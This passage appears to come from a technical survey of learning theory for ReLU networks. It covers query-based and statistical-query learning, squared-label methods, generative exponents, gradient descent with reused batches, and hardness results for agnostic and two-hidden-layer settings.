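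*Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) proves that a learner who can choose the inputs can learn any two-layer ReLU network, with arbitrary signs, directions and biases, in time polynomial in $d$, $k$, $1/\epsilon$ and bounds on the weights and biases. Part of the motivation is model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a deployed network from its outputs.

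The method starts from a random line through the input space. Along this line the network is piecewise linear, with a kink where each neuron switches on or off. The gradient jumps there by the neuron's weight vector times its output weight, up to sign, so comparing the gradients on either side of an isolated kink is enough to recover the neuron.

Kinks can be too close together to separate, however. In one dimension, the function

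$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-a)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-a-\delta)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-2a-\delta)$$

is a tent of width $\delta$ and height $\delta/2$, and zero everywhere else. The three-neuron function looks much the same along a line that crosses one of its wedges. Earlier extraction methods searched for kinks by comparing the slope at the middle of an interval with the slopes at its ends. Here all three slopes are usually zero, so the search cannot tell which half to keep. Any method needs about $1/\delta$ queries to find the tent. Rescaling the function to norm 1 does not make the tent wider, so error relative to the norm is out of reach even for a learner that chooses its inputs.

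Chen and colleagues show that kinks cluster in this way only when the neurons are similar, and that a much smaller network can then replace the whole group. Their algorithm divides the line into short equal intervals and estimates the gradient and the constant term at each midpoint. It takes the differences between these estimates as candidate neurons and uses linear regression to find a combination that predicts well.

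This relies on exact answers. Learning with chosen inputs is harder in the *agnostic* setting, where the labels may deviate arbitrarily from the best network. *Agnostically Learning Multi-index Models with Queries* (2023) gives an algorithm for sums of ReLUs that makes only polynomially many queries, but it also draws a number of random examples that is exponential in a power of $1/\epsilon$.

*Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2026) determines almost exactly how much choosing the inputs helps in learning a single ReLU with a bias. Suppose the neuron is active on a fraction $p$ of the inputs. With noise-free labels, a learner that chooses its inputs can try about $1/p$ of them to find one active point and then query about $d$ points around it. A learner with random examples needs about $1/p$ examples for each of the $d$ active points. For $d=1000$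 and $p=0.001$, the first learner needs about 2,000 labels and the second about a million. Even when the labels are adversarial, the paper's algorithm uses about $d + 1/p$ labels, up to logarithmic factors, and its error is within a constant factor of the best ReLU's error, plus $\epsilon$.

Much of this advantage disappears if the learner can only choose which of $m$ random inputs to have labelled. Even without noise, it then needs $d/(p\log m)$ labels, up to logarithmic factors. To use far fewer, it must either construct its own inputs or choose from a very large pool.

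## Queries that use the label nonlinearly

A learner with only random examples can also find the ring's hidden plane quickly if it squares the labels. The lower bounds for the ring and subset families apply only to queries of the form $\mathbf{E}[y\,g(x)]$. They do not cover averages such as $\mathbf{E}[y^2g(x)]$, and some of the simplest of these are enough for both families.

### Squared labels and the ring

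Let $f(x)=F(Wx)$ be a ring of ReLU neurons with noise-free labels, and let $P$ be the projection onto its hidden plane. The learner estimates the matrix

$$A=\mathbf{E}\big[y^2(xx^{\top}-I)\big].$$

This matrix equals $\mathbf{E}[f^2]\,P$, which we can check in three steps.

1. Let $v$ be a unit vector perpendicular to the plane. Then $v\cdot x$ is independent of the label and has mean 0 and variance 1, so $v^{\top}Av=\mathbf{E}[y^2]\,\mathbf{E}[(v\cdot x)^2-1]=0$. For any $u$ perpendicular to $v$, the average of $y^2(u\cdot x)(v\cdot x)$ is zero for the same reason. So $A$ is zero outside the plane.
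2. Rotating the plane by $\pi/r$ turns $F$ into $-F$ and leaves $F^2$ unchanged, so the rotation also leaves $A$ unchanged. If $A$ had two different eigenvalues within the plane, the line of the larger one would have to stay in place, but a rotation by 90 degrees or less moves every line. Within the plane, $A$ is therefore a multiple of the identity.
3. ReLU neurons without biases scale with their input, so $F=R\,G(\theta)$, where $R$ is the distance from the origin and $G$ depends only on the angle. For a Gaussian point in the plane, $R$ and $\theta$ are independent, $\mathbf{E}[R^2]=2$ and $\mathbf{E}[R^4]=8$. The two eigenvalues of $A$ add up to $\mathbf{E}[F^2(R^2-2)]=(8-4)\,\mathbf{E}[G^2]$. Since $\mathbf{E}[F^2]=2\,\mathbf{E}[G^2]$, each eigenvalue is $\mathbf{E}[F^2]$.

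The smallest ring, $F=|p|-|q|$, confirms the formula. Its mean square is $1+1-2\cdot\frac2\pi=2-\frac4\pi$, or about 0.73. Expanding the square in the first diagonal entry gives

$$\mathbf{E}\big[(|p|-|q|)^2(p^2-1)\big]=\mathbf{E}[p^4-p^2]-2\,\mathbf{E}\big[|p|^3-|p|\big]\,\mathbf{E}|q|=2-\frac4\pi .$$

The second diagonal entry is the same by symmetry, and the off-diagonal entry is zero because flipping the sign of $p$ does not change $F$.

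If we rescale the ring to norm 1, $A$ is the projection $P$. In 1,000 dimensions it has two eigenvalues of 1 and 998 of zero, and a learner needs 500,500 queries to estimate all its entries. A formal statistical query is bounded, so the learner has to cap very large values of $y$ and $x$, which requires a modestly smaller tolerance. An error of $10^{-4}$ in each entry changes no eigenvalue by more than 0.1, so the top two eigenvectors still nearly span the plane. Once the learner knows the plane, it only has to find the ring's orientation, which it can do by trying a grid of angles and comparing each candidate with the labels. By contrast, at tolerance $10^{-4}$ and $r=10$, a correlational learner needs about $10^{15}$ queries for a one in three chance of making any progress.

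Squaring helps because it removes the cancellation. The average of $F$ over any circle around the origin is zero, but the average of $F^2$ over a circle of radius $R$ is proportional to $R^2$. Inputs with large positive or negative labels therefore tend to lie farther from the origin in the hidden plane.

The method still works when the labels have independent noise with mean zero. The noise raises the average of $y^2$ by the same amount at every input, so $A$ stays the same, although estimating it takes more examples. The method fails if the labels are $\pm1$, because $y^2$ is then always 1.

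### Squared labels and the subset family

For the subset family, the learner needs only the diagonal of the same matrix. If coordinate $i$ is not in $S$, then $x_i$ is independent of the label, so the average of $y^2(x_i^2-1)$ is zero. The average is the same for every $i$ in $S$, because reordering those coordinates does not change $f_S$.

The scaling argument gives the size of this average. Let $R^2=\sum_{i\in S}x_i^2$, so that $\mathbf{E}[R^2]=s$ and $\mathbf{E}[R^4]=s(s+2)$. Since $f_S^2$ is $R^2$ times a function of the direction, $\mathbf{E}[f_S^2R^2]=(s+2)\,\mathbf{E}[f_S^2]$, and therefore

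$$\sum_{i\in S}\mathbf{E}\big[y^2(x_i^2-1)\big]=(s+2-s)\,\mathbf{E}[f_S^2]=2\,\mathbf{E}[f_S^2].$$

Each chosen coordinate contributes $2\,\mathbf{E}[f_S^2]/s$. For $s=10$ and functions of norm 1, this contribution is 0.2, so the learner can compute 1,000 averages and pick out the ten that are not near zero. It can also confirm each coordinate separately, which is impossible with correlational queries.

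The same calculation applies to every ReLU network without biases, with $R$ measured in the span of its weight vectors. The trace of $A$ is $2\,\mathbf{E}[f^2]$, so $A$ is nonzero for any choice of signs and directions unless the network is zero. However, a nonzero $A$ may not capture every direction the network depends on.

### Orthogonal families that are easy to learn

Goel and colleagues point out that orthogonality alone cannot give lower bounds for all statistical queries. Their example is the Hermite polynomials in $d$ variables, which form an orthogonal family of size $d^{O(s)}$ at degree $s$, so correlational learners need about $d^{\Omega(s)}$ queries. But Andoni and colleagues gave a statistical query algorithm in 2014 whose running time is exponential in $s$ but not of order $d^s$, and another in 2019 that takes time polynomial in $d$ and $\log s$.

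Such reductions are possible when the label is the product of $s$ unknown coordinates, $y=\prod_{i\in S}x_i$. The average of $y^2(x_i^2-1)$ is $\mathbf{E}[x_i^4-x_i^2]=2$ for the chosen coordinates and zero for the others. Estimating it takes many more examples as $s$ grows, because $\mathbf{E}[y^4]=3^s$, or 59,049 for $s=10$. Using $\log|y|$ instead of $y^2$ avoids this exponential growth. Since $\log|y|=\sum_{i\in S}\log|x_i|$, the average of $\log|y|\,(x_i^2-1)$ is 1 for the chosen coordinates and zero for the others, and the variance of $\log|y|$ is only $s\pi^2/8$, or about 12 for $s=10$.

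Vempala and Wilmes (2019), in *Gradient Descent for One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, give a more general reason why lower bounds for real-valued functions are hard to extend. If any two functions in a finite family agree with probability zero at a random input, a single noise-free example $(x,y)$ identifies the target, because almost surely only one function in the family has the value $y$ at $x$. A learner can do the same with statistical queries by numbering the $M$ functions in binary and making one query for each digit. Each query $q(x,y)$ finds the member of the family with value $y$ at $x$ and returns the corresponding digit of its number. The exact average is the target's digit, so any tolerance below $\tfrac12$ is enough. For a trillion functions, this takes 40 queries.

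This algorithm is inefficient, since evaluating a query can require searching the whole family. The queries also depend on the exact value of the label, so a little noise would ruin them. But the proofs for correlational queries bound only the number of queries and allow unlimited computation, so no proof of that kind can cover all statistical queries on such a family.

The ring family meets the condition. Within each sector, a ring function is linear and has a nonzero gradient in its own plane. Two rings could agree on a set of positive probability only if they shared a gradient, and two nearly orthogonal planes share only the zero vector. The ReLU subset family does not meet the condition. For $s=2$, the functions for $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$ agree whenever $|x_1|$ is the smallest of the three absolute values and $x_2$ and $x_3$ have the same sign, which happens for one input in six. For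 $s\ge4$, every $f_S$ is zero wherever the absolute value of one coordinate in $S$ exceeds the sum of the others' absolute values, so any two members agree on some inputs. The Vempala–Wilmes argument therefore does not apply to the subset family, but queries that square the label still solve it. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of agreement to prove a bound for all statistical queries on deeper networks.

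Vempala and Wilmes prove lower bounds for correlational queries, for queries that change slowly with the label, and for labels with Gaussian noise, because they consider arbitrary queries too general a model. The second and third bounds depend on the scale of the labels. The hard functions are polynomials on a sphere, divided by their largest value. For degree 4 in 1,000 dimensions, this makes a typical label about $5\times10^{-6}$, and a slowly changing query hardly responds to differences that small. Allowing the query to change faster by some factor weakens the bound by the same factor. The squared-label queries for the two ReLU families do not need such sensitivity.

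### The generative exponent

For targets that depend on one direction, $y=\sigma(w\cdot x)$, it is known precisely how much a learner can gain by transforming labels. As described earlier, the information exponent of $\sigma$ determines how hard these targets are to learn for correlational learners. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) defines the generative exponent $k^*$ as the smallest information exponent that any transformation $T(y)$ of the label can produce. Equivalently, if $z=w\cdot x$, then $k^*$ is the lowest degree $t\ge1$ for which the average of $h_t(z)$ among examples with a given label depends on the label.

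Take $\sigma(z)=z^3-3z$, which is proportional to $h_3$ and has information exponent 3. Because $z^3-3z-2=(z+1)^2(z-2)$, the label exceeds 2 exactly when $z$ exceeds 2. If $T(y)$ is 1 for labels above 2 and 0 otherwise, then

$$\mathbf{E}[T(y)\,x]=\frac{e^{-2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,w\approx0.054\,w .$$

The average of $x$ over examples with large labels thus points along $w$, so the generative exponent is 1. For an even function $\sigma$, such as $h_{10}$, the exponent is at least 2 because $z$ and $-z$ have the same label. Damian and colleagues show that the exponent is at most 2 for every polynomial.

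They also prove that statistical query algorithms with polynomially many queries need about $d^{k^*/2}$ examples, under the usual conversion from tolerance to examples. Their matching algorithm transforms the labels, estimates a contracted Hermite moment of degree $k^*$, and refines the resulting direction. *Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition* (2025) shows that the same proof covers both general and correlational statistical query learners, with the information exponent replacing the generative exponent in the correlational case.

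| Target $\sigma(z)$ | Information exponent | Generative exponent | Examples, correlational | Examples, any statistical queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $h_3(z)$ | 3 | 1 | $d^{3/2}$ | $d$ |
| $h_{10}(z)$ | 10 | 2 | $d^5$ | $d$ |
| $z^2e^{-z^2}$ | 4 | 4 | $d^2$ | $d^2$ |

For $h_{10}$ in 1,000 dimensions, the count falls from $10^{15}$ to the order of a thousand.

In the last row, no transformation helps. With $u=z^2$ the label is $ue^{-u}$, so a typical label has one solution $u_1<1$ and another $u_2>1$. By the change-of-variables formula, the probability of each solution is proportional to $1/|1-u|$. The average of $u-1$ given the label is therefore proportional to

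$$\frac{u_1-1}{|u_1-1|}+\frac{u_2-1}{|u_2-1|}=-1+1=0 .$$

The label thus contains no information about the average of $z^2$. Such functions exist for every exponent, but they need careful tuning.

### How gradient descent obtains powers of the label

Gradient descent on the squared loss uses only correlational queries if every step uses the exact gradient or fresh examples. If two steps use the same examples, the second gradient contains higher powers of the label. Take a student neuron with smooth activation $\varphi$ and weight vector $w$, and suppose its output is small enough to ignore in the error. A step of size $\eta$ on the example $(x,y)$ gives

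$$w'=w+\eta\,y\,\varphi'(w\cdot x)\,x .$$

A second step on the same example moves the weights in the direction $y\,\varphi'(w'\cdot x)\,x$. Now $w'\cdot x$ differs from $z=w\cdot x$ by $\eta\,|x|^2y\,\varphi'(z)$, and $|x|^2$ is close to $d$. Expanding in $\eta$ gives

$$y\,\varphi'(w'\cdot x)\approx y\,\varphi'(z)+\eta d\,y^2\,\varphi'(z)\varphi''(z)+\cdots$$

The second term is a squared-label query. If the second step used a fresh example, the term would contain the product of two independent labels instead of a square.

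For the ring, the average effect of this term perpendicular to $w$ is, to lowest order, a constant times $Aw$. Since $Aw=\mathbf{E}[f^2]\,Pw$, this effect is proportional to the part of $w$ that lies in the hidden plane. If the constant, which depends on $\varphi$, is positive, each pair of steps enlarges that part in proportion to its current size. The part starts at about $d^{-1/2}$, so if each pair of steps enlarges it by a fixed factor, it reaches constant size after a number of steps proportional to $\log d$.

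Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, proved that two steps on one batch of order $d$ examples can be enough. This disproved a conjecture in *SGD learning on neural networks* that reusing examples could do no better than the correlational bound. In simulations with $d=5000$ and 15,000 examples, two steps gave the student a clear overlap with the target direction for $h_3$, while a student trained on fresh batches learned nothing.

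Neither method made progress on $h_4$ in the simulations. Dandi and colleagues prove that the number of steps must grow with $d$ if $\mathbf{E}[T(y)(v\cdot x)]=0$ for every smooth transformation $T$ and every direction $v$ in the target subspace. The ReLU versions of both hard families have this property because $r$ and $s$ are even, which makes $f(-x)=f(x)$. The result is consistent with the logarithmic number of steps calculated above.

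Whether reuse helps depends on the step size. For $h_3$, *From Information to Generative Exponent* proves that training still needs about $d^2$ examples if $\eta$ is below $d^{-3/2}$, but only about $d$ if $\eta$ is of order $1/d$. In 1,000 dimensions, that is a million examples compared with a thousand, ignoring constants and logarithms. The paper also obtains $y^2$ without updating the same weights twice, by training first the output weight and then the weight vector on the same example. Another way to use the label nonlinearly is to change the loss. For instance, the gradient of the absolute error $|h_\theta(x)-y|$ depends on $y$ only through the sign of $h_\theta(x)-y$, which is not linear in $y$.

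Two steps on the same data with a step size of order $1/d$ do not reach the optimal rate when the generative exponent is above 2. In *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) reach this rate for every generative exponent by combining nonlinear updates with gradients averaged over perturbed weights. In their experiments with $z^2e^{-z^2}$, the number of examples grew roughly as $d^2$, as the theory predicts. Their guarantees are for a single hidden direction, so they do not directly cover the ring.

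### Several hidden directions

*The Generative Leap* (Damian, Lee and Bruna, 2025) extends the exponent to targets that depend on a fixed number of directions. The learner first finds the directions that some transformation of the label makes detectable at the lowest possible degree. It then treats the input's coordinates along those directions as part of the label and searches for the remaining directions. The generative leap is the highest degree needed at any stage. It is at most 2 for every continuous piecewise linear function, a class that includes ReLU networks of any depth, with or without biases. For any fixed network of this kind, a number of examples proportional to $d$ is therefore enough to find the subspace it depends on.

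One transformation may not be enough. Consider the four-neuron network

$$f(x)=|x_1|-\tfrac2\pi|x_2| .$$

The average of $y^2(x_2^2-1)$ is $2\cdot\frac4{\pi^2}-\frac8{\pi^2}=0$, so the matrix $A$ contains only the first direction. But a label below $-1$ requires $|x_2|>\pi/2$, so averaging $x_2^2-1$ over examples with such labels gives a positive number. The algorithm of Damian, Lee and Bruna doesn't need to guess a transformation of the label, because it compares pairs of examples and gives more weight to pairs with similar labels, which amounts to averaging over infinitely many transformations.

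Their result holds the network fixed while $d$ grows, and the constant can be exponential in the number of hidden directions. They illustrate this with

$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}z_i^2+\operatorname{sign}(z_1z_2\cdots z_m),$$

where the $z_i$ are the input's coordinates along $m$ hidden directions. The sum of squares makes it easy to find the space spanned by the first $m-1$ directions, but it looks the same along every direction in that space. Finding the last direction requires the individual axes, and the paper conjectures that this takes at least about $d\,e^{m}$ examples.

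Sums of rings cause a similar difficulty at the first stage. If $m$ rings of norm 1 lie in perpendicular planes and their sum is divided by $\sqrt m$, the cross terms average to zero, so $A$ is $1/m$ times the projection onto the $2m$-dimensional space spanned by the planes. For $m=100$ and $d=1000$, squared labels narrow the search from 1000 dimensions to 200 but do not separate the planes within them, and a grid search in that space takes time exponential in $m$. Higher powers of the label may separate these planes, but a general algorithm would have to work for every arrangement of neurons.

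Each ring in this example also contributes only 1 percent of the label's variance, and the other 99 rings act as noise. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) finds that many unlearned neurons can act as noise in this way even when the labels themselves are noiseless. Efficient learning can then require far more examples than the information-theoretic minimum, even when the generative exponent is 2. *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (2026) gives a more favorable result for sums of neurons whose output weights follow a hierarchy from strong to weak. It shows that two-layer networks can learn a broad class of these sums at the optimal rate.

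For ReLU networks without biases, Chen and colleagues cite an earlier statistical query algorithm whose running time is a fixed power of $d$ times a factor exponential in a power of $k/\epsilon$. No correlational algorithm can achieve this, because on the ring family the exponent of $d$ must grow with $k$. But the extra factor is polynomial only for very small networks and moderate accuracy. An algorithm can use squared labels to find the hidden structure of the ring and subset families in polynomial time, but no known algorithm learns every two-layer ReLU network in time polynomial in $d$, $k$ and $1/\epsilon$.

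## Settings in which every statistical query algorithm fails

Squaring the labels solves the ring and subset families because each label is a real number equal to the network's output. There are lower bounds for all statistical query algorithms when the labels are binary, when they may differ arbitrarily from the best network's output, or when the network has a second hidden layer.

### Binary labels

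Goel and colleagues consider labels that are $1$ or $-1$, where the network's output determines only the probability of each. They take $\mathbf{E}[y\mid x]=\tanh(f(x))$, so the label is $1$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-2f(x)})$, as in logistic regression. Squaring the label gives no information because $y^2=1$ for every example. Other nonlinear queries don't help either, because a correlational query can replace any statistical query when labels are binary, as shown earlier. To average $\tanh(f(x))^2$ against a function of $x$, a learner would need two independent labels for the same input, and random Gaussian inputs never repeat.

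Both families remain hard when tanh is applied to the output, because tanh is an odd function, so $\tanh(f)$ changes sign whenever $f$ does and the earlier proofs still work. The functions also keep norms large enough for the lower bounds to be meaningful. For the subset family, Goel and colleagues prove that the norm of $\tanh(f_S)$ is at least $e^{-O(s)}$, an inverse polynomial in $k=2^s$.

The theorem is that any statistical query learner needs $d^{\Omega(\log k)}$ queries or tolerance $d^{-\Omega(\log k)}$, even if it only has to predict labels slightly better than chance. The proof shows that learning is at least as hard as distinguishing the data from examples whose labels are coin flips, because a learner that predicted better than chance could distinguish them with one more query, the correlation between its predictions and the labels. Distinguishing them is hard because the oracle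 answers every query as if the labels were random, and by the counting argument each answer rules out only a few networks.

Goel, Gollakota and Klivans state a stronger bound for the ring family, under which an algorithm needs either tolerance $d^{-\Theta(k)}$ or $2^{d^c}$ queries, for a constant $c$ between 0 and $\tfrac12$. The bound holds for any odd output function with values between $-1$ and $1$, including the sign function, so the labels don't have to be random. If the label is the sign of the ring's output, the hidden plane consists of $2r$ equal sectors with alternating labels. The earlier count of about $10^{17}$ queries at tolerance 0.001, for $r=10$ and $d=1000$, then holds for all statistical queries, not only correlational ones.

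### One neuron with arbitrary labels

A single ReLU with noise-free labels is easy to learn because its degree-1 moment is $w/2$. Goel, Gollakota and Klivans prove that the agnostic version, in which the learner must nearly match the best ReLU whatever the labels are, is hard for all statistical query algorithms. Their proof uses boosting to turn many calls to a learner for one neuron into a learner for ring networks with binary labels.

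The one-neuron learner they assume accepts any labels. It returns a function $h$, no larger in norm than a ReLU, that satisfies

$$\mathbf{E}[y\,h(x)]\ \ge\ \max_{\pm,\;|w|\le1}\mathbf{E}[\pm y\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)]-\epsilon .$$

Let the binary labels have mean $\tanh(f(x))$, where $f$ is a ring scaled to total output weight 1. The boosting algorithm starts from $g_0=0$ and builds an estimate $g_t$ of $f$ in rounds, each with two steps.

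1. It gives the one-neuron learner the residuals $y-\tanh(g_t(x))$ as labels and receives a function $h$.
2. It sets $g_{t+1}=(1-\gamma_t)g_t+\gamma_t h$ with $\gamma_t=2/(t+2)$.

This makes progress because some neuron always correlates with the residuals. At each input their mean is $u=\tanh(f)-\tanh(g_t)$. Since tanh is increasing and its slope is at most 1, $(f-g_t)\,u\ge u^2$, and so

$$\mathbf{E}[f\,u]\ \ge\ \mathbf{E}[g_t\,u]+\mathbf{E}[u^2].$$

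The ring $f$ is a weighted average of signed ReLUs, so at least one of them correlates with $u$ as strongly as $f$ does. The one-neuron learner must return an $h$ that nearly matches that correlation, so a step toward $h$ improves the estimate until $\mathbf{E}[u^2]$ is small. This is the Frank–Wolfe method of convex optimization applied to the loss $\log\cosh(g)-yg$, which for binary labels is the logistic loss up to a constant. After $T$ rounds, $\mathbf{E}[u^2]\le16/(T+2)$.

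The one-neuron learner has to be agnostic because the residuals do not look like the output of a ReLU. The residuals are real numbers, but the boosting algorithm knows $g_t$, so it can rewrite any query about a residual as a query about the binary label $y$. The bound for binary labels therefore applies to every statistical query the one-neuron learner makes.

The October 2020 version of the paper shows that a learner with tolerance $d^{-\Theta(\epsilon^{-1/12})}$ needs at least $2^{d^c}\epsilon$ queries. The exponent $1/12$ comes from a loose estimate. Boosting reaches an error of about $\sqrt\epsilon$, which must be smaller than the norm of $\tanh(f)$. The paper bounds that norm from below by a constant times $k^{-6}$, but the exact formula for the ring shows that $f$ has norm about $2.6/k^2$, and tanh hardly changes such small outputs. The argument therefore works for $k$ up to order $\epsilon^{-1/4}$,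 and the tolerance becomes $d^{-\Theta(\epsilon^{-1/4})}$.

Even with this correction, the reduction needs a very accurate one-neuron learner. For a ring of 20 neurons, $f$ has norm 0.0065. The proof requires reaching a third of that norm, which takes about 3.4 million rounds and a one-neuron learner with $\epsilon$ near $6\times10^{-7}$.

### Polynomial approximation and sharper exponents

In *Near-Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLUs* (2020), Diakonikolas, Kane and Zarifis independently proved bounds of $d^{\mathrm{poly}(1/\epsilon)}$ by constructing hard binary labels directly. (A halfspace is a neuron whose activation is the sign function.) In *The Optimality of Polynomial Regression for Agnostic Learning under Gaussian Marginals* (2021), Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues then found the best such labels for any given neuron.

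Take a halfspace $\varphi(w\cdot x)$ and let the labels be $\pm1$ with mean $g(w\cdot x)$. To defeat statistical queries, $g$ should be uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree below $t$. For the agnostic problem to be meaningful, $g$ must still correlate with $\varphi$. Finding the best $g$ is an infinite-dimensional linear program, and by duality

$$\max_g\ \mathbf{E}[g\,\varphi]=\min_{\deg p<t}\mathbf{E}\,|\varphi-p| .$$

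One direction follows from $\mathbf{E}[g\varphi]=\mathbf{E}[g(\varphi-p)]\le\mathbf{E}|\varphi-p|$ for every such $p$. If low-degree polynomials approximate $\varphi$ well, the learner can fit one. Otherwise, there are labels that correlate with $\varphi$ but that no statistical query learner can distinguish from coin flips unless it has a tolerance of $d^{-\Omega(t)}$ or makes exponentially many queries.

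For halfspaces, the required degree is of order $1/\epsilon^2$, so agnostic learning has complexity $d^{\Theta(1/\epsilon^2)}$. For ReLUs, a version of the argument for real-valued functions gives lower bounds of $d^{\Omega(1/\epsilon)}$ for all statistical query algorithms and $d^{\Omega(\epsilon^{-4/3})}$ for correlational ones. Here $\epsilon$ is the excess root-mean-square error, not the loss of correlation in the boosting argument. Diakonikolas and colleagues report that the exponent of $1/\epsilon$ in the 2020 results for ReLUs was $1/36$. The polynomial fit described earlier matches the correlational bound, but a method that uses the labels nonlinearly might still be faster.

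These bounds apply to algorithms that must achieve an error within $\epsilon$ of the best neuron's. For halfspaces, a polynomial-time algorithm achieves an error of at most a constant multiple of the best error, plus $\epsilon$.

### Label noise and several hidden directions

Two papers from 2025 extend the analysis to functions of $K$ hidden directions. One of them, *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for Robustly Learning Real-valued Multi-index Models* by Diakonikolas and colleagues, treats real-valued labels. Suppose a learner has found a part $V$ of the hidden subspace, but $V$ alone does not predict the label well enough. Suppose also that, among examples with a given label and a given position in $V$, the other hidden coordinates have the same moments as a Gaussian up to degree $m$. The learner then needs tolerance of about $d^{-m/4}$ or exponentially many queries. If some moment of degree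 at most $m$ always differs, even after a limited amount of adversarial label noise, the paper's algorithm learns the function in time $d^{O(m)}2^{\mathrm{poly}(K/\epsilon)}$, up to factors that do not depend on $d$.

The usual proofs of such lower bounds compare probability densities in a way that gives infinity when the label is an exact function of the input. Diakonikolas and colleagues use Fourier analysis instead, so their bound can also apply to noise-free functions. But it doesn't show that noise-free ReLU networks without biases are hard to learn, because degree 2 is always enough for them. The paper gives an algorithm that learns such networks from $d^2\,2^{O(K^3L^2/\epsilon^2)}$ examples, where $L$ limits how fast the output changes with the input and $\epsilon$ is the squared error.

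With finitely many labels, even random noise can make learning hard. In *Robust Learning of Multi-index Models via Iterative Subspace Approximation*, Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2025) consider classifiers that compute $K$ linear functions of the input and return the index of the largest. With clean labels, linear programming learns these classifiers from about $dK/\epsilon$ examples. If the labels are randomly corrupted, statistical query algorithms need complexity $d^{\Omega(K)}$ to come within an inverse polynomial in $K$ of the best error.

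With two classes, flipping each label with probability $\eta < \tfrac12$ multiplies every correlation by $1-2\eta$, so it cannot erase any of them. With more classes, noise can erase some correlations completely. Suppose four classes are numbered 0 to 3 around a circle, and the noise keeps a label with probability 0.4, moves it to each neighbour with probability 0.25, and moves it to the opposite class with probability 0.1. The correct label is still the most likely one, but the noisy label is even with probability $\tfrac12$ whatever the true class.

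### Two hidden layers without noise

Chen, Gollakota and colleagues prove that statistical query algorithms cannot efficiently learn ReLU networks with two hidden layers from Gaussian inputs, even when the labels are real-valued and noise-free. They start with a function that is hard to learn on random bits and carry it over to Gaussian inputs, a step called lifting.

Suppose a learner has $n$ random bits $b$ and their label $f(b)$. It can draw $n$ independent Gaussian numbers, keep their absolute values, and make the $j$th number positive if $b_j=1$ and negative if $b_j=0$. The result $z$ is a standard Gaussian vector whose signs encode $b$. If an algorithm could learn $f(\operatorname{sign}(z))$ from Gaussian inputs, the learner could use it to learn $f$ on bits.

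But $f(\operatorname{sign}(z))$ is not a ReLU network, because ReLU networks are continuous and the sign function jumps at zero. A network can replace the jump with a steep ramp from 0 to 1 between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. When some $z_j$ falls in that interval, the network evaluates $f$ at a point with a coordinate strictly between 0 and 1, and the learner cannot produce the matching label because it has only the value $f(b)$.

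Daniely and Vardi solved this problem in 2021 by switching the output off in the gaps. Let $B$ be a bump that equals 1 between $-\delta$ and $\delta$ and falls to 0 at $\pm2\delta$. Their network computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(f(\mathrm{ramp}(z))-\sum_jB(z_j)\Big).$$

The values of $f$ lie between 0 and 1, so a single coordinate in a gap makes the output zero. When no coordinate is in a gap, the ramps return the exact bits. In both cases the output equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(f(b)-\sum_jB(z_j))$, which the learner can compute from its example. The ramps and bumps add one hidden layer and the outer ReLU adds another, so the lifted network has two more than $f$.

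Chen and colleagues manage with one extra layer. They take $f$ to be a parity, which depends only on the number of ones among the bits in a set $S$. One hidden layer can compute it as a zigzag function of $\sum_{j\in S}b_j$. They write $f$ as a sum over the possible values of this count and, for each value, build a one-layer component that is zero if the count is any other whole number or if any bump equals 1. For two coordinates with bump values $s_1$ and $s_2$, the second property comes from the combination

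$$\psi(s_1,s_2)-\psi(1,s_2)-\psi(s_1,1)+\psi(1,1),$$

which cancels whenever $s_1=1$ or $s_2=1$. The components form the second hidden layer and replace the outer ReLU. The first layer is still necessary in this construction, because it turns Gaussian coordinates into bits.

For $n$ coordinates, the full combination has $2^n$ terms. Chen and colleagues use a shorter one with about $n^{O(m)}$ terms, where $m$ grows slowly with $n$. It works as long as at most $m$ coordinates are in gaps at once, and they make the gaps so narrow that the probability of more than $m$ being in gaps is at most $n^{-9m^2}$. They then treat the network as a function of $d=n^m$ inputs that ignores all but the first $n$, which makes its size polynomial in $d$. Learning a parity of $n$ bits requires about $2^n\tau^2$ queries, which is superpolynomial in $d$.

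In one version of the theorem, the number of queries is at least of order

$$2^{\,2^{\sqrt{\log_2d}}}\,\tau^2$$

for every tolerance $\tau$ down to $2^{-(\log_2d)^{3/2}}$. This eventually exceeds every polynomial, but only in enormous dimensions. For $d=2^{20}$, about a million, and $\tau=0.001$, the expression is about 5.

The hardness also concerns only very accurate learning. The components are zero when every bump is zero, so the network's output can be nonzero only if some coordinate lies on or inside a bump. This happens for at most a fraction $2n^{1-10m}$ of the inputs, so a learner that always outputs zero has a tiny error, though still an inverse polynomial in $d$. The Vempala–Wilmes argument does not apply because these zeros make any two of the networks agree on nearly all inputs. Daniely and Vardi's version does not have this weakness, because it turns a learner with squared error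 $1/64$ into one that predicts $f$ with squared error $1/16$.

### Learning with rounding and inputs made of bits

The two-layer lifting is less convincing when applied to parities, because an algorithm outside the statistical query model can learn the lifted networks. The algorithm keeps only examples with exactly one small nonzero bump, finds the parity of their signs, and solves for $S$ by Gaussian elimination. Chen and colleagues therefore give a second proof that uses functions from cryptography.

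In the learning with rounding problem, a secret vector $w$ and random inputs $x$ each have $n$ integer entries between 0 and $q-1$. The label is $w\cdot x$ modulo $q$, rounded to one of $p<q$ evenly spaced values. For example, with $q=8$ and $p=2$, $w\cdot x=13$ leaves remainder 5, which rounds to level 1. Rounding discards the low-order information that Gaussian elimination would need. The task is to distinguish these labels from random ones, and cryptographers have proposed encryption schemes that rely on this being hard.

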